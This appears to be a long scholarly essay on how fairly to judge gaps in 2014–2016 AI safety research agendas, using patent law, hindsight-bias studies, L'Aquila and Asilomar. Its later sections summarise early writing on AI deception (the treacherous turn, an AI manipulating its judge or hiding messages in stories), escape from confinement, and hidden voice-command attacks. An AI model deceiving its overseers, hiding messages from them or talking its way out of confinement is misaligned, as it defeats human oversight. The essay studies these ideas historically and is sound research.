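One of the patents in the case was for a cap that sealed insecticide sprayers during shipping. Its owner pointed out that a competitor had long tried and failed to make one. The judges still found the cap obvious, because a 1953 patent for a pouring spout cap contained a very similar seal, and they said that keeping a bottle closed was the same mechanical problem in both cases. Nobody seemed to have looked up the earlier patent, but the judges decided this made no difference because a simple search would have found it.

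This standard is much stricter than the one in *Roe*, where the judges excused an anaesthetist who had not heard of a method that some American publications mentioned. The difference makes sense, because refusing a patent only withholds a reward, while a finding of negligence blames someone. To decide whether an omission from the agendas was negligent, a critic should ask what a competent researcher would probably have come across. The patent standard is more useful for learning from the gaps. If a problem had already been described in a neighbouring field's literature but went unread, whoever writes the next agenda knows where to search.

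We can apply the patent test to an omission by treating the missing research problem as the invention. The question is then whether an ordinary AI researcher who knew the literature in June 2016 would have thought of proposing it. If other competent people wrote similar lists and left it out too, it was probably less obvious than it looks now. This is weaker evidence than the failure of others in a patent case, because the people who wrote those lists had not been trying to find the missing problem. A long-felt need is harder to interpret. If people had been complaining about a danger for years, the danger was known, but it may have been difficult to turn into something researchers could work on.

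### Mandel's mock jurors

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested whether people can judge obviousness fairly once they know the invention. Participants acting as jurors read about real patent disputes, including the field, the prior art and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. Some also read a sentence that revealed the invention. For a new fishing lure, 23 percent of those who did not know the solution thought it would have been obvious, compared with 54 percent of those who did. For a product that taught baseball skills, the figures were 34 and 71 percent, according to Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), which combines the original experiment with an identical one from 2007.

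These experiments are closer to the problem of judging the agendas than Fischhoff's were, because the uninformed jurors had to judge whether someone would think of an idea that nobody had described to them. The differences of 31 and 37 percentage points were also much larger than Fischhoff's average of about 11, but the figures are not strictly comparable because Fischhoff's students gave probabilities and Mandel's jurors answered yes or no.

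Warning the jurors about hindsight did not significantly reduce the bias, and neither did having them follow the steps from *Graham*. A critic of the agendas should therefore not assume that working through a checklist will produce a fair answer. *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel 2007) proposed splitting the decision into parts to keep hindsight out. Similarly, in a review of the agendas, one person could describe what a well-read researcher knew in 2016, without being told which omissions were under discussion, and another could use that description to judge the omissions.

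Even without hindsight, people are bad at judging what is obvious to somebody else. Mandel cites a study in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and expected listeners to recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3 percent. In the same way, a critic who knows about hostile instructions hidden in text may find them plainly described in an old computer security paper, where a researcher reading it in 2015 would have seen only a point about databases.

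### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009, a series of small earthquakes shook the Italian town of L'Aquila. On 31 March, six scientists met to discuss the danger with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department. About a week later, a large earthquake killed more than 300 people.

In October 2012, a court found all seven guilty of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad thought the court was punishing experts for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody knows how to do. The trial judge, Marco Billi, denied this and, according to IFLScience, said the scientists were at fault for failing to investigate the risk thoroughly. Physics World reports that Billi, in his 943-page written reasons, also blamed the defendants for going along uncritically with a "media operation". Rosen (2014) describes a wiretapped conversation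 in which De Bernardinis's superior called the meeting a "media move" to calm the public.

In November 2014, three appeal judges cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon 2014). Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. The courts had evidence that some victims had meant to leave their homes but changed their minds after hearing De Bernardinis's advice. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both the scientists' acquittals and De Bernardinis's reduced sentence in November 2015.

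All the judges knew that the earthquake had happened, so knowing about a disaster does not force people to blame the experts. That knowledge does make it important to say exactly what the experts did wrong. De Bernardinis could not have predicted the earthquake, but he could have foreseen that people would act on official reassurance. An agenda that told its readers not to worry about misuse would deserve similar criticism, but one that did not mention misuse gave no such advice, although some readers probably took the omission as reassurance.

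### Writing history backwards

In 1931, the British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who wrote about the past as progress towards the present. He called this the whig interpretation of history, after the political party whose supporters told English history as the steady growth of liberty. These historians divided people into those who had helped progress and those who had hindered it, and made little effort to understand the second group. Butterfield thought historians should look for how the past differed from the present and explain what people were trying to do in their own circumstances.

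A whig historian of AI safety would rank the papers of 2016 by how well they anticipated chatbots. Such a historian would treat Soares and Fallenstein's interest in logical uncertainty as a mistake, without asking what they hoped to achieve by studying it. Butterfield would have us read an agenda as an answer to its authors' own questions, and some of its gaps exist because those questions differed from ours.

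Some historians of science have replied that nobody in their field can follow this advice completely, because they choose what to study partly by what later turned out to be important. The six test omissions were also chosen partly for this reason. A critic can use present knowledge to choose which gaps to examine, as long as they judge those gaps by what people knew and wanted at the time.

### Alternatives that nobody thinks of

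The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists regularly fail to think of serious alternatives to the theories they accept. In his historical examples, later scientists adopted an alternative that the earlier evidence had supported about as well as the theory accepted at the time.

Heredity is one example. Darwin suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry a parent's features to the child. He does not seem to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent had merely passed on. He could have thought of this without any new experiment.

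Stanford argued against confidence in present-day theories. If able scientists have repeatedly overlooked good alternatives, today's scientists are probably overlooking some too. The argument also affects how we should blame individuals. When nearly everyone in a field makes a certain kind of mistake, including the best people, making it is not much evidence of carelessness. It would therefore be unreasonable to single out four documents for not predicting that language models would dominate.

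This defence works best for gaps caused by a paradigm. It hardly applies to a danger already described in print, because at least one person had thought of it. It is also weak for misuse, since people have always used tools to hurt one another and no new theory is needed to see the danger. Some philosophers reply to Stanford that a large scientific community can find alternatives that its individual members miss. If they are right, the authors could have reduced the risk of gaps by showing their drafts to people from other fields.

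### Four questions for an omission

Together, these ideas suggest four questions to ask before blaming the authors of an agenda for an omission.

- Was the problem in print? Someone must have described it before the agenda appeared. A paper from 2018 does not count, however simple its idea looks.
- Could the authors have found it? A paper that their colleagues were discussing counts for much more than one in a distant field that used different terms.
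- Could they have stated it as a workable problem? "Criminals might use AI" is a worry. An agenda needs something that a researcher could start on, with the systems and methods available at the time.
- Was it worth a place over what they listed? The critic has to name a listed problem that deserved the space less, using the probabilities of the time.

The imaginary airship committee, for example, overlooked static sparks, although a journal article had described the danger. The members could have found the article if they read that journal, and they could have proposed a workable study, such as measuring how much charge builds up on different fabrics. If their list included cabin comfort, sparks deserved that place more, and the omission was a fault. If every item on the list was at least as dangerous as sparks, the omission still meets the definition of a foreseeable blind spot, but the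 committee's choice was defensible.

### How little one omission may reveal

A critic may also want to conclude that the authors were careless. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the omission supports that conclusion. We multiply the prior odds that the authors were careless by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that careless authors would leave the problem out divided by the probability that careful authors would.

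The percentages here are illustrative. A list of five or eight problems has no room for most of what could go wrong, so even careful authors might leave out a given problem 80 percent of the time, and careless authors 95 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. If we initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the authors were careless (odds of 1 to 4), the omission should raise it to only about 23 percent.

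| What the authors did | Careful authors do this | Careless authors do this | Likelihood ratio | Chance they were careless, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a typical problem | 80% | 95% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Included that problem | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Left out a problem for which all four answers are yes | 10% | 50% | 5 | 56% |

With these numbers, including a problem that most people miss is much stronger evidence of care than omitting it is evidence of carelessness. This is one reason to score the whole list and not only its gaps. The last row shows why the four questions matter. An omission is strong evidence of carelessness only if careful authors would rarely have made it, and they would rarely omit a problem that was in print, easy to find, ready to work on and more important than something on their list.

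Several omissions together are stronger evidence than one, but perhaps not by much. If six typical omissions were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 2.8, raising the 20 percent to 41 percent. But they are probably not independent, because a single decision, such as the one in *Concrete Problems* to deal only with accidents, can account for more than one gap. Counting each gap separately would count that decision several times.

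### Whether these standards excuse too much

A critic could object that authors can escape blame at each of the four questions, so someone determined to excuse them will always find a way. The authors can say that the paper was obscure, that they never saw it, that nobody could have worked on the problem yet, or that the list was full.

To guard against hindsight, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most American patent cases, required evidence that something in the prior art, the problem itself or a skilled person's knowledge would have prompted someone to combine existing ideas before it would call the combination obvious. *Not So Obvious After All* argues that, for this court, almost nothing was obvious. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc* (2007), a dispute over an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the US Supreme Court rejected the rigid use of that requirement.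 The pedal and the sensor already existed, and the judges thought an ordinary engineer, "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", would have put them together. They acknowledged the danger of hindsight bias but refused to let it rule out common sense. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, found that courts judged substantially more inventions obvious after the decision.

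The objection holds against a strict version of the four questions, and *KSR* suggests how to loosen them. In that case, the Supreme Court warned against relying too heavily on published articles, because people in many fields seldom write down what they find obvious. A critic should therefore be able to use other dated evidence, such as a recorded talk, and to argue that a competent researcher would have combined two published ideas. The critic still has to cite both ideas and explain why someone in 2016 would have combined them.

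Common practice is not a complete excuse either. Hand's barge opinion mentions an 1843 case in which a schooner broke loose in a gale and hit another ship. Nobody was aboard, and the judge held the schooner liable even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. Similarly, the fact that nobody in AI safety read computer security papers would not excuse the authors if reading a few took little effort and there was good reason to expect something useful in them.

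Some avoidable omissions will still go unblamed because the evidence that they were avoidable has disappeared or never existed. That is a real drawback, but blaming people too readily also does harm. Denning worried in *Roe* that doctors who feared lawsuits would think more of their own safety than of their patients. According to Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*, international scientific bodies criticized the L'Aquila trial, warning that the threat of prosecution could deter scientists from advising governments. Authors who expected blame for every gap could protect themselves by listing every danger they could think of.

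## How other fields have graded their old lists of problems

A fair grade for a list has to cover both what is on it and what is missing. A hit is a listed problem that became important, a false alarm is a listed problem that did not, and a miss is an important problem missing from the list. People in several other fields have reviewed old lists and decisions, and their results depended heavily on how they counted.

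### Fifteen conservation issues after ten years

Conservation biologists began listing future problems because they had missed the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed these costs, although they could perhaps have foreseen them if they had been looking. In 2009, Bill Sutherland and 22 colleagues carried out the first "horizon scan" and listed fifteen little-known issues that might affect wildlife around the world. They published the list as *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010).

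*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) used scientific papers and news coverage to assess what had become of each issue a decade later.

| Effect after ten years | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread (including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat) | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Five of the panel's 15 issues (33 percent) were hits if only widespread effects count, and 11 (73 percent) if moderate effects count too. Sutherland and Ockendon were more generous, writing that almost all the issues had grown in importance. The graders were not independent, since eight of the nine had helped compile the original list.

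These figures cover only the issues on the list, so they don't show whether 5 out of 15 is a good score. If a third of the suggestions the panel rejected also went on to have widespread effects, the panel did no better than picking at random.

The current procedure produces the information needed for that comparison. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues), 26 participants consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues. They reduced these to 88 by removing some and merging others, and each participant privately scored all 88 from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. They discussed 35 of them at a workshop, scored those again, and published the 15 with the highest median ranks. In 2036, someone could grade the rejected issues along with the published ones.

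A horizon scan is supposed to find developments that have not yet started and are not widely known. The participants left out recent cuts to research funding because the cuts were already happening and widely known. A critic in 2036 who called this omission a blind spot would have misunderstood the list's purpose.

A good warning can also look like a false alarm if the harm is prevented. The 2016 scan listed the risk of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melted. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues say they cannot determine whether listing an issue changes what happens to it. Research agendas raise the same difficulty, because the research they propose is meant to prevent the harm.

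Another group of conservation scientists graded something closer to a research agenda, a 2008 list of 100 questions for researchers to answer. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (2018), they used a questionnaire and a literature review to judge each question's relevance separately from the effort that had gone into it. Separate grades would suit the AI agendas too, because a problem can stay important while hardly anyone works on it.

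### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense wanted to know what kinds of research had led to better weapons. Teams of specialists had about three months to study each of twenty recent weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment. They worked out what was new in each compared with the equipment it replaced, then traced the new parts back to the ideas and experiments behind them. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, reports that the teams identified 710 of these ideas and experiments, and classified 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent, or about two, came from undirected science, which is done to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

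The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, examined the origins of the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. It classified about 70 percent of the events it found as "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without a practical use in mind.

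The usual explanation is that the two groups looked back over different lengths of time. The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War, while the TRACES researchers went back to the 1850s. By the TRACES count, 70 percent of the non-mission research was complete twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the research aimed at a particular use.

We can use those percentages to estimate how much the window matters. Suppose an invention depends on 100 earlier events, of which 70 were non-mission research and 30 were aimed at a use. Someone who looks back only twenty years will find 21 of the first group (30 percent) and about 19 of the second (62 percent). Non-mission research then makes up 53 percent of the events found, rather than 70 percent.

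That is a large change, but it is far too small to explain the difference between 70 percent and 0.3 percent. The Hindsight teams had also compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they did not count any science that both weapons relied on. The TRACES researchers chose inventions that were new in kind, and they defined their categories differently. Each study's result also suited its sponsor.

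Both groups counted every event equally. The transistor was one of the few events that the Hindsight teams credited to basic science, and it probably mattered more than dozens of the others. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of scientific knowledge as a whole.

The choice of time window also affects how we grade AI safety agendas. In Project Hindsight, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research took twenty or more. The four agendas are ten to twelve years old in 2026. That may be long enough to assess *Concrete Problems*, which focused on problems ready for experiments. It is probably too early to say whether the more theoretical topics in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, such as logical uncertainty, were false alarms.

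### What the Asilomar organisers set aside

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species and put the result into bacteria. Some worried they might accidentally create a new disease, for example by putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

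*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three and a half days of mostly technical discussion about which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them. The participants agreed that work should continue with safeguards, and the day after the meeting a committee of the US National Institutes of Health adopted their statement as interim rules.

The Asilomar organisers deliberately kept the subject narrow. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew many participants were worried about biological weapons, but they expected the topic to provoke alarm and ruled it out, saying the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. They also set aside wider ethical questions about genetic engineering to concentrate on laboratory safety, which they had to settle before research could continue.

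Later opinion of this choice is divided. Many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later to discuss it with historians, ethicists and officials. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), written by the reunion's convener, reports a consensus that the 1975 meeting succeeded only because the organisers restricted it to safety. The article in South Seattle Emerald calls the appeal to the treaty a pretense. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was planning secret weapons work with the new techniques, and it sent three scientists to the meeting. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), an essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, refers to its "dark side".

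It would be unfair to blame the organisers for not knowing about a secret programme, but they did know that their colleagues were worried, and people could examine their stated reason for excluding weapons at the time. A critic therefore needs evidence from 1975 that the treaty was unlikely to work. AI safety researchers also said what they were leaving out, and critics can test their reasons in the same way.

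The evidence against the organisers is stronger on public involvement. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from a group called Science for the People. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, argued that scientists should not make these decisions without the public. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting. According to Fredrickson, about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and town meetings followed. We can identify this omission without hindsight because the participants received the objection during the meeting. A wider meeting might still have reached no agreement at all.

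The danger the scientists spent most of their time on turned out to be smaller than they had feared. By 1977, experts no longer saw a serious risk that the standard laboratory strain of gut bacteria could become a dangerous germ. Judged by outcomes, the meeting produced something close to a false alarm and at least one miss. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 about having raised the alarm, he replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do" (Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*).

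People now cite Asilomar to support both narrow and broad agendas. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise the anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become "this mythical sort of event".

### Old forecasts of technology

Forecasts are easier to grade than agendas because they are claims about what will happen. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they expected by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight reviewers judge the forecasts. Fewer than half had come true by 2000. The reviewers judged about 80 percent of those in computing and communication correct, but no more than 50 percent in any other field.

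*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) similarly found that predictions about computers and robots were more accurate than predictions about other technologies, although its data did not show why.

A safety agenda is mainly about what a technology will do to people, which seems harder to predict than how the technology itself will change, so the agendas may not have had an unusually predictable subject. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about technological change itself. Expertise helped little if at all, which weakens the argument that the agendas' authors should have seen a danger coming because they were experts.

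Albright's reviewers could count hits and false alarms by checking a list of forecasts, but finding misses also requires a list of things the forecasters could have included.

### Scoring a list of five

Suppose that in 2016 a field has 20 candidate problems and an agenda has room for five. Ten years later, eight of the 20 have become important. Even a perfect choice of five would have left out three of them.

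Someone who picks five problems at random will get 5 × 8/20 = 2 hits on average. The table compares that result with those of the best possible list and a list with four hits.

| List | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Rightly left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 5 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Four hits | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Random, on average | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The second list left out four of the eight important problems, but any list of five would have left out at least three. A critic who counts only misses would overlook that four of the five problems on the list were important. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five problems from 20, only 896 include at least four of the important eight, so a random list would do this well about 6 percent of the time.

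Three hits would still have beaten the average, but a random list does at least that well about 30 percent of the time. One short list rarely gives enough evidence to distinguish good judgement from luck.

The result also depends on who chooses the candidates. If a critic splits the unimportant problems more finely, making 100 candidates instead of 20, a random list will average only 0.4 hits, and the same authors will seem much more skilled. If the critic includes only problems that matter today, every listed problem is a hit by definition and nothing can count as rightly left out. The six test omissions all matter today, so they all count as misses from the start.

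A fairer set of candidates, like the 88 issues in the conservation scan, would come from documents written before the outcome. Someone who did not know which problems had made the list could then grade each candidate's importance. Any important problem missing from the list would still have to pass the four-question test for omissions before it counted against anyone.

### Why AI safety is harder to score

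Conservation biologists have carried out a scan every year since 2009, so they can look for patterns across many lists. AI safety has only four agendas from the period, and their authors did not work independently.

No panel has the authority to decide which AI problems became important, and researchers disagree about several of them. One grader may call Soares and Fallenstein's work on decision theory a false alarm, while another thinks its importance will become clear only when machines are much more capable. A critic could calculate the score both ways and report the difference.

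The kind of technology has also changed. The Hindsight teams could compare a missile with an older missile that did the same job, but a language model is not an improved version of an office robot. When the paradigm changes, several listed problems can become less important at once, while several unlisted ones become more important. The 6 percent in the example depends on each choice succeeding or failing independently. If one wrong expectation about how developers would build AI can spoil half a list, even careful authors will sometimes do worse than chance.

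## What was in print by the end of 2016

The question of whether a problem was in print before an agenda appeared needs more than a yes or no. An aside in a footnote and a published experiment both count as print, but the experiment gives an agenda's authors far more to work with. A scale with five steps is more useful:

- no trace: nobody wrote about the problem under any name;
- passing mention: a writer names it in a sentence or two and moves on;
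- argued at length: a writer gives reasons to think it real or serious;
- posed as a research problem: a writer asks a question that a researcher could start work on;
- studied by experiment: someone builds or tests something and reports what happened.

A problem can skip steps. Security researchers, for example, often demonstrate an attack before anyone has argued that it matters.

A footnote in the 2014 MIRI agenda mentions the interests of sentient machines in passing. Soares and Fallenstein called a system aligned if it reliably pursues goals that serve human interests. In the footnote they added that "sentient beings" would be more careful wording, because they would not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or, "if we build them", of sentient machines. Whether AI systems can suffer has since become a research topic of its own. The footnote shows that a lack of imagination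 doesn't explain its absence from the agenda's research questions. But they asked no question about it and gave no guidance to a reader who wanted to study it.

In the same document, they treated corrigibility as a research problem. They asked what kind of reasoning would lead a system to treat itself as incomplete and possibly flawed. They explained that penalising deception would not be enough, because the system could look for behaviour just outside the definition of deception. They also gave readers a smaller problem to start on: write preferences for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to cause or prevent the press.

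### The six omissions in dated texts

By 2016, discussions of deliberate misuse were easy to find in print. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, called intentionally malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed eleven kinds of people who might build a malevolent AI, from armies and criminals to doomsday cults and AI safety researchers in need of funding. They knew of hundreds of papers on making AI safe and none on how someone would design it to do harm. The danger was harder to turn into research. Yampolskiy thought that little could stop malicious AI once AI was widespread, and most of the harms that Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined came from a machine able to stage coups and dominate markets. But Twitter users had already abused an ordinary chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, by getting it to post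 racist messages. Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later, as *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) records in a passage on abuse.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called faked good behaviour the treacherous turn. A machine behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. Soares and Fallenstein cited the book when they warned that punishing a reinforcement learner for trying to take control would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it could win. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, August 2016) gave the more everyday example of an AI that a person rewards for writing good stories. A clever enough system might manipulate the judge, and even a weaker one might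 plagiarise. A system could also hide secret messages in a story without lowering its score. The paper posed the research problem of how to train a system to help its overseer assess its work accurately. Experiments on faked good behaviour are harder to find, partly because few systems of the time could have detected that someone was testing them.

The closest match for the measurement of dangerous capabilities is in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, published in 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The survey proposed "tripwires", alarms that would go off when a confined AI was about to break out. One possible trigger was a high score on some measure of general ability, and the survey asked whether existing measures of machine intelligence could be improved for this purpose. It also asked what should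 follow an alarm, including how to shut the system down and what emergency plan a government should have ready. Companies' safety frameworks in 2026 similarly combine tests with planned precautions, but today's testers look for particular abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, rather than general ability. The survey also named self-improvement, strategic planning and manipulation as abilities that could make a system dangerous, but did not propose tests for them.

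Removable safety training is the hardest to place, because in 2016 few systems had any safety training to remove. The broader idea that someone could turn a safe system bad after its release was already familiar. Yampolskiy noted that a hacker who flipped one sign in a system's goal could make it cause cancer instead of curing it, and Pistono and Yampolskiy noted that open-source code might let people with little skill convert a safe AI into a malevolent one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated something similar with two small humanoid robots. One played a person choosing between two buttons, and the other was a helper that had information about which was right. The helper predicted the result of each possible action and scored it for the person (*h*) and for itself (*r*). When it chose the action with the highest *h*, it pointed out the right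 button. When the experimenters changed one line of code so that it maximised *r*, it went to the button itself. When they changed the line so that it maximised −*h*, it steered the person to the wrong button. But programmers had written these rules by hand, and a trained network has no such line to edit. Only later research showed how little extra training can have the same effect.

The nearest precedent for hostile instructions hidden in text is hostile instructions hidden in sound. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Cocaine Noodles*, examined differences between how people and devices recognise speech, and described how an attacker might use them to defraud victims or install malware. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, produced audio that sounded like noise to people but that phones recognised as speech. Their slides give the example of a command to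 text a premium-rate number. As in prompt injection, the device acts on a stranger's words as if they came from its owner. Related research on images was older. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues found a fast way to generate such changes. Taylor and colleagues cited Goodfellow's paper in their talk, but as an example of odd borderline cases that technically satisfy a goal, with no attacker involved. Carlini and colleagues, who worked in computer security, presented their audio as an attack on machine learning. (Nicholas Carlini later co-wrote the revised list of 2021.)

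Yampolskiy wrote one sentence about AI agents acting together, saying that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe. The 2015 survey asked what would happen if several projects approached superhuman AI at once. It cited one argument that the race would cause accidents and another that the rivals would keep one another in check. Soares and Fallenstein had already discussed programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Bárász and colleagues had found in 2014 that some programs can cooperate reliably without being exploited if each can read the other's code and prove things about what it will do. That is a working model of AI agents interacting, but Soares and Fallenstein were interested in it for their theory of good decisions. The situations in these texts are fairly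 different from the large teams of ordinary agents that developers use in 2026.

| Omission | Earliest source found for each step | Where the match falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Research problem: 2015 survey. Argued at length: Yampolskiy, November 2015. Experiment: Vanderelst and Winfield, June 2016 | The survey's questions are about weapons and cyberattacks, and the experiment is about robots |
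| Faked good behaviour | Argued at length: Bostrom, 2014. Research problem: Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014 | They asked how to remove the incentive to deceive, not how to test for deception |
| Measurement of dangerous capabilities | Research problem: 2015 survey | It proposes a measure of general ability, not tests for particular harms |
| Removable safety training | Passing mention: Yampolskiy, November 2015. Argued at length and experiment: Vanderelst and Winfield, June 2016 | The safety came from hand-written rules, not training |
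| Hostile instructions hidden in text | Experiment: Vaidya and colleagues, August 2015 | The instructions were in sound |
| AI agents acting together | Research problem: Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014, on cooperation, and 2015 survey, on rival projects | Neither deals with teams of ordinary agents |

These entries show the least that was in print, since someone may still find an older text or one that went further. "No trace" is almost impossible to establish, because that would require checking everything published in the period under every name the problem might have had.

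The end of 2016 is also a generous cut-off, because it lets in texts that appeared after some or all of the agendas. Few of the texts here by people who wrote none of the agendas came early enough for all four, though Bostrom's book and the 2013 paper on images did. The 2015 survey, *Cocaine Noodles* and Yampolskiy's taxonomy came too late for the 2014 agenda but in time for the two of 2016. Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper appeared a month before *Concrete Problems*, which was probably almost finished by then. *Hidden Voice Commands* and the talk about the story-writing AI came after all four. Later texts like these are evidence of what some people could think of in 2016, but they cannot show that the people who wrote the agendas ignored anything.

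### Two longer lists from the same circle

A short agenda may leave out a problem because its authors never thought of it or because they had no room for it. Longer lists from the same period help distinguish the two cases. The 2015 survey is 27 pages long and builds on Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's priorities and on MIRI's 2014 agenda. The Future of Life Institute wrote it partly for people who might apply for its research grants, warned them that some important questions were surely missing, and invited them to propose others.

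The survey covers several subjects that the short agendas omit or treat more briefly. One chapter is about forecasting AI progress, including how much warning people would have before general AI arrived. A section on detecting a machine's intent to deceive suggests that being able to inspect a system's reasoning might matter even more than confining it. Other sections discuss how to keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer. They call for research on whether it could talk its guards into releasing it, or signal to the outside world by varying its power consumption.

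This attention to confinement brought the contributors close to the problem of hostile instructions hidden in text. They asked whether an AI could tamper with its own log files by inserting special control characters, and when a person could safely copy and paste its output. They recognised that text could carry an attack, but they imagined the AI as the attacker and the people reading its output as the targets, whereas in prompt injection an outsider writes the text and the AI reads it.

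Richard Mallah, who had contributed to the survey, compiled an even longer list, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). He finished this version on 2 January 2017, as material for a conference, and drew heavily on all four agendas. At least one author of each agenda commented on it (Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor), so the list is good evidence of what people close to the agendas could name about six months after the last one appeared.

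Mallah devoted a chapter to security, covering teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, data that an adversary has poisoned, and the need to protect an AI's goals from tampering. Mallah also suggested planting fake vulnerabilities that only a misbehaving system would exploit. In the chapter on control, Mallah wrote that there was "extremely little research" on how one algorithm can control another that may have different goals.

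Misuse gets three sentences in 41 pages. Mallah described technical ways to reduce it as "very underexplored" and gave only one example, requiring many operators or many sources of values. That might suit one powerful machine controlled by a committee, but it would do little about a chatbot that anyone can use. Vanderelst and Winfield had gone further and concluded that engineering could not prevent the misuse of robots and that laws were needed. They considered making each robot check its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

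These lists make it hard to argue that the agendas' authors and their colleagues could not have imagined misuse, deception or attacks on a system's goals, but they are much weaker evidence that those problems deserved a place on a short list. The survey also asks whether aristocrats were happy without jobs and what made countries cooperate on Concorde. A list that long includes many questions its authors would drop if they had to choose five.

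### How a search of old texts can mislead

Searching with today's terms finds too little. Almost nobody in 2015 wrote about "prompt injection" in AI or "dangerous capability evaluations". The closest work was about hidden voice commands, tripwires and ethical robots. For the idea that safety training can be removed, a better search term may be "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old task when it learns a new one. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. Researchers on forgetting mostly saw it as a nuisance to overcome, but it would help an attacker who wants a model to stop refusing requests.

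Translating old words too freely can make a text seem to have predicted more than it did. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of dangers collected from many documents, bases one of its classifications on Yampolskiy's taxonomy. Its example of one category, deliberate harm after a system's release, is a person using a large language model to write fake political news. The example fits the category well, but Yampolskiy had in mind harms like hackers taking over a military robot. A reader who meets the taxonomy through the newer example could easily think that Yampolskiy had predicted chatbots.

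The story-writing AI carries the same risk. A reader in 2026 notices it at once because it resembles a modern chatbot that learns from people's ratings, but in the talk it was one of several imaginary systems, along with one that recognises cats and one that makes sandwiches.

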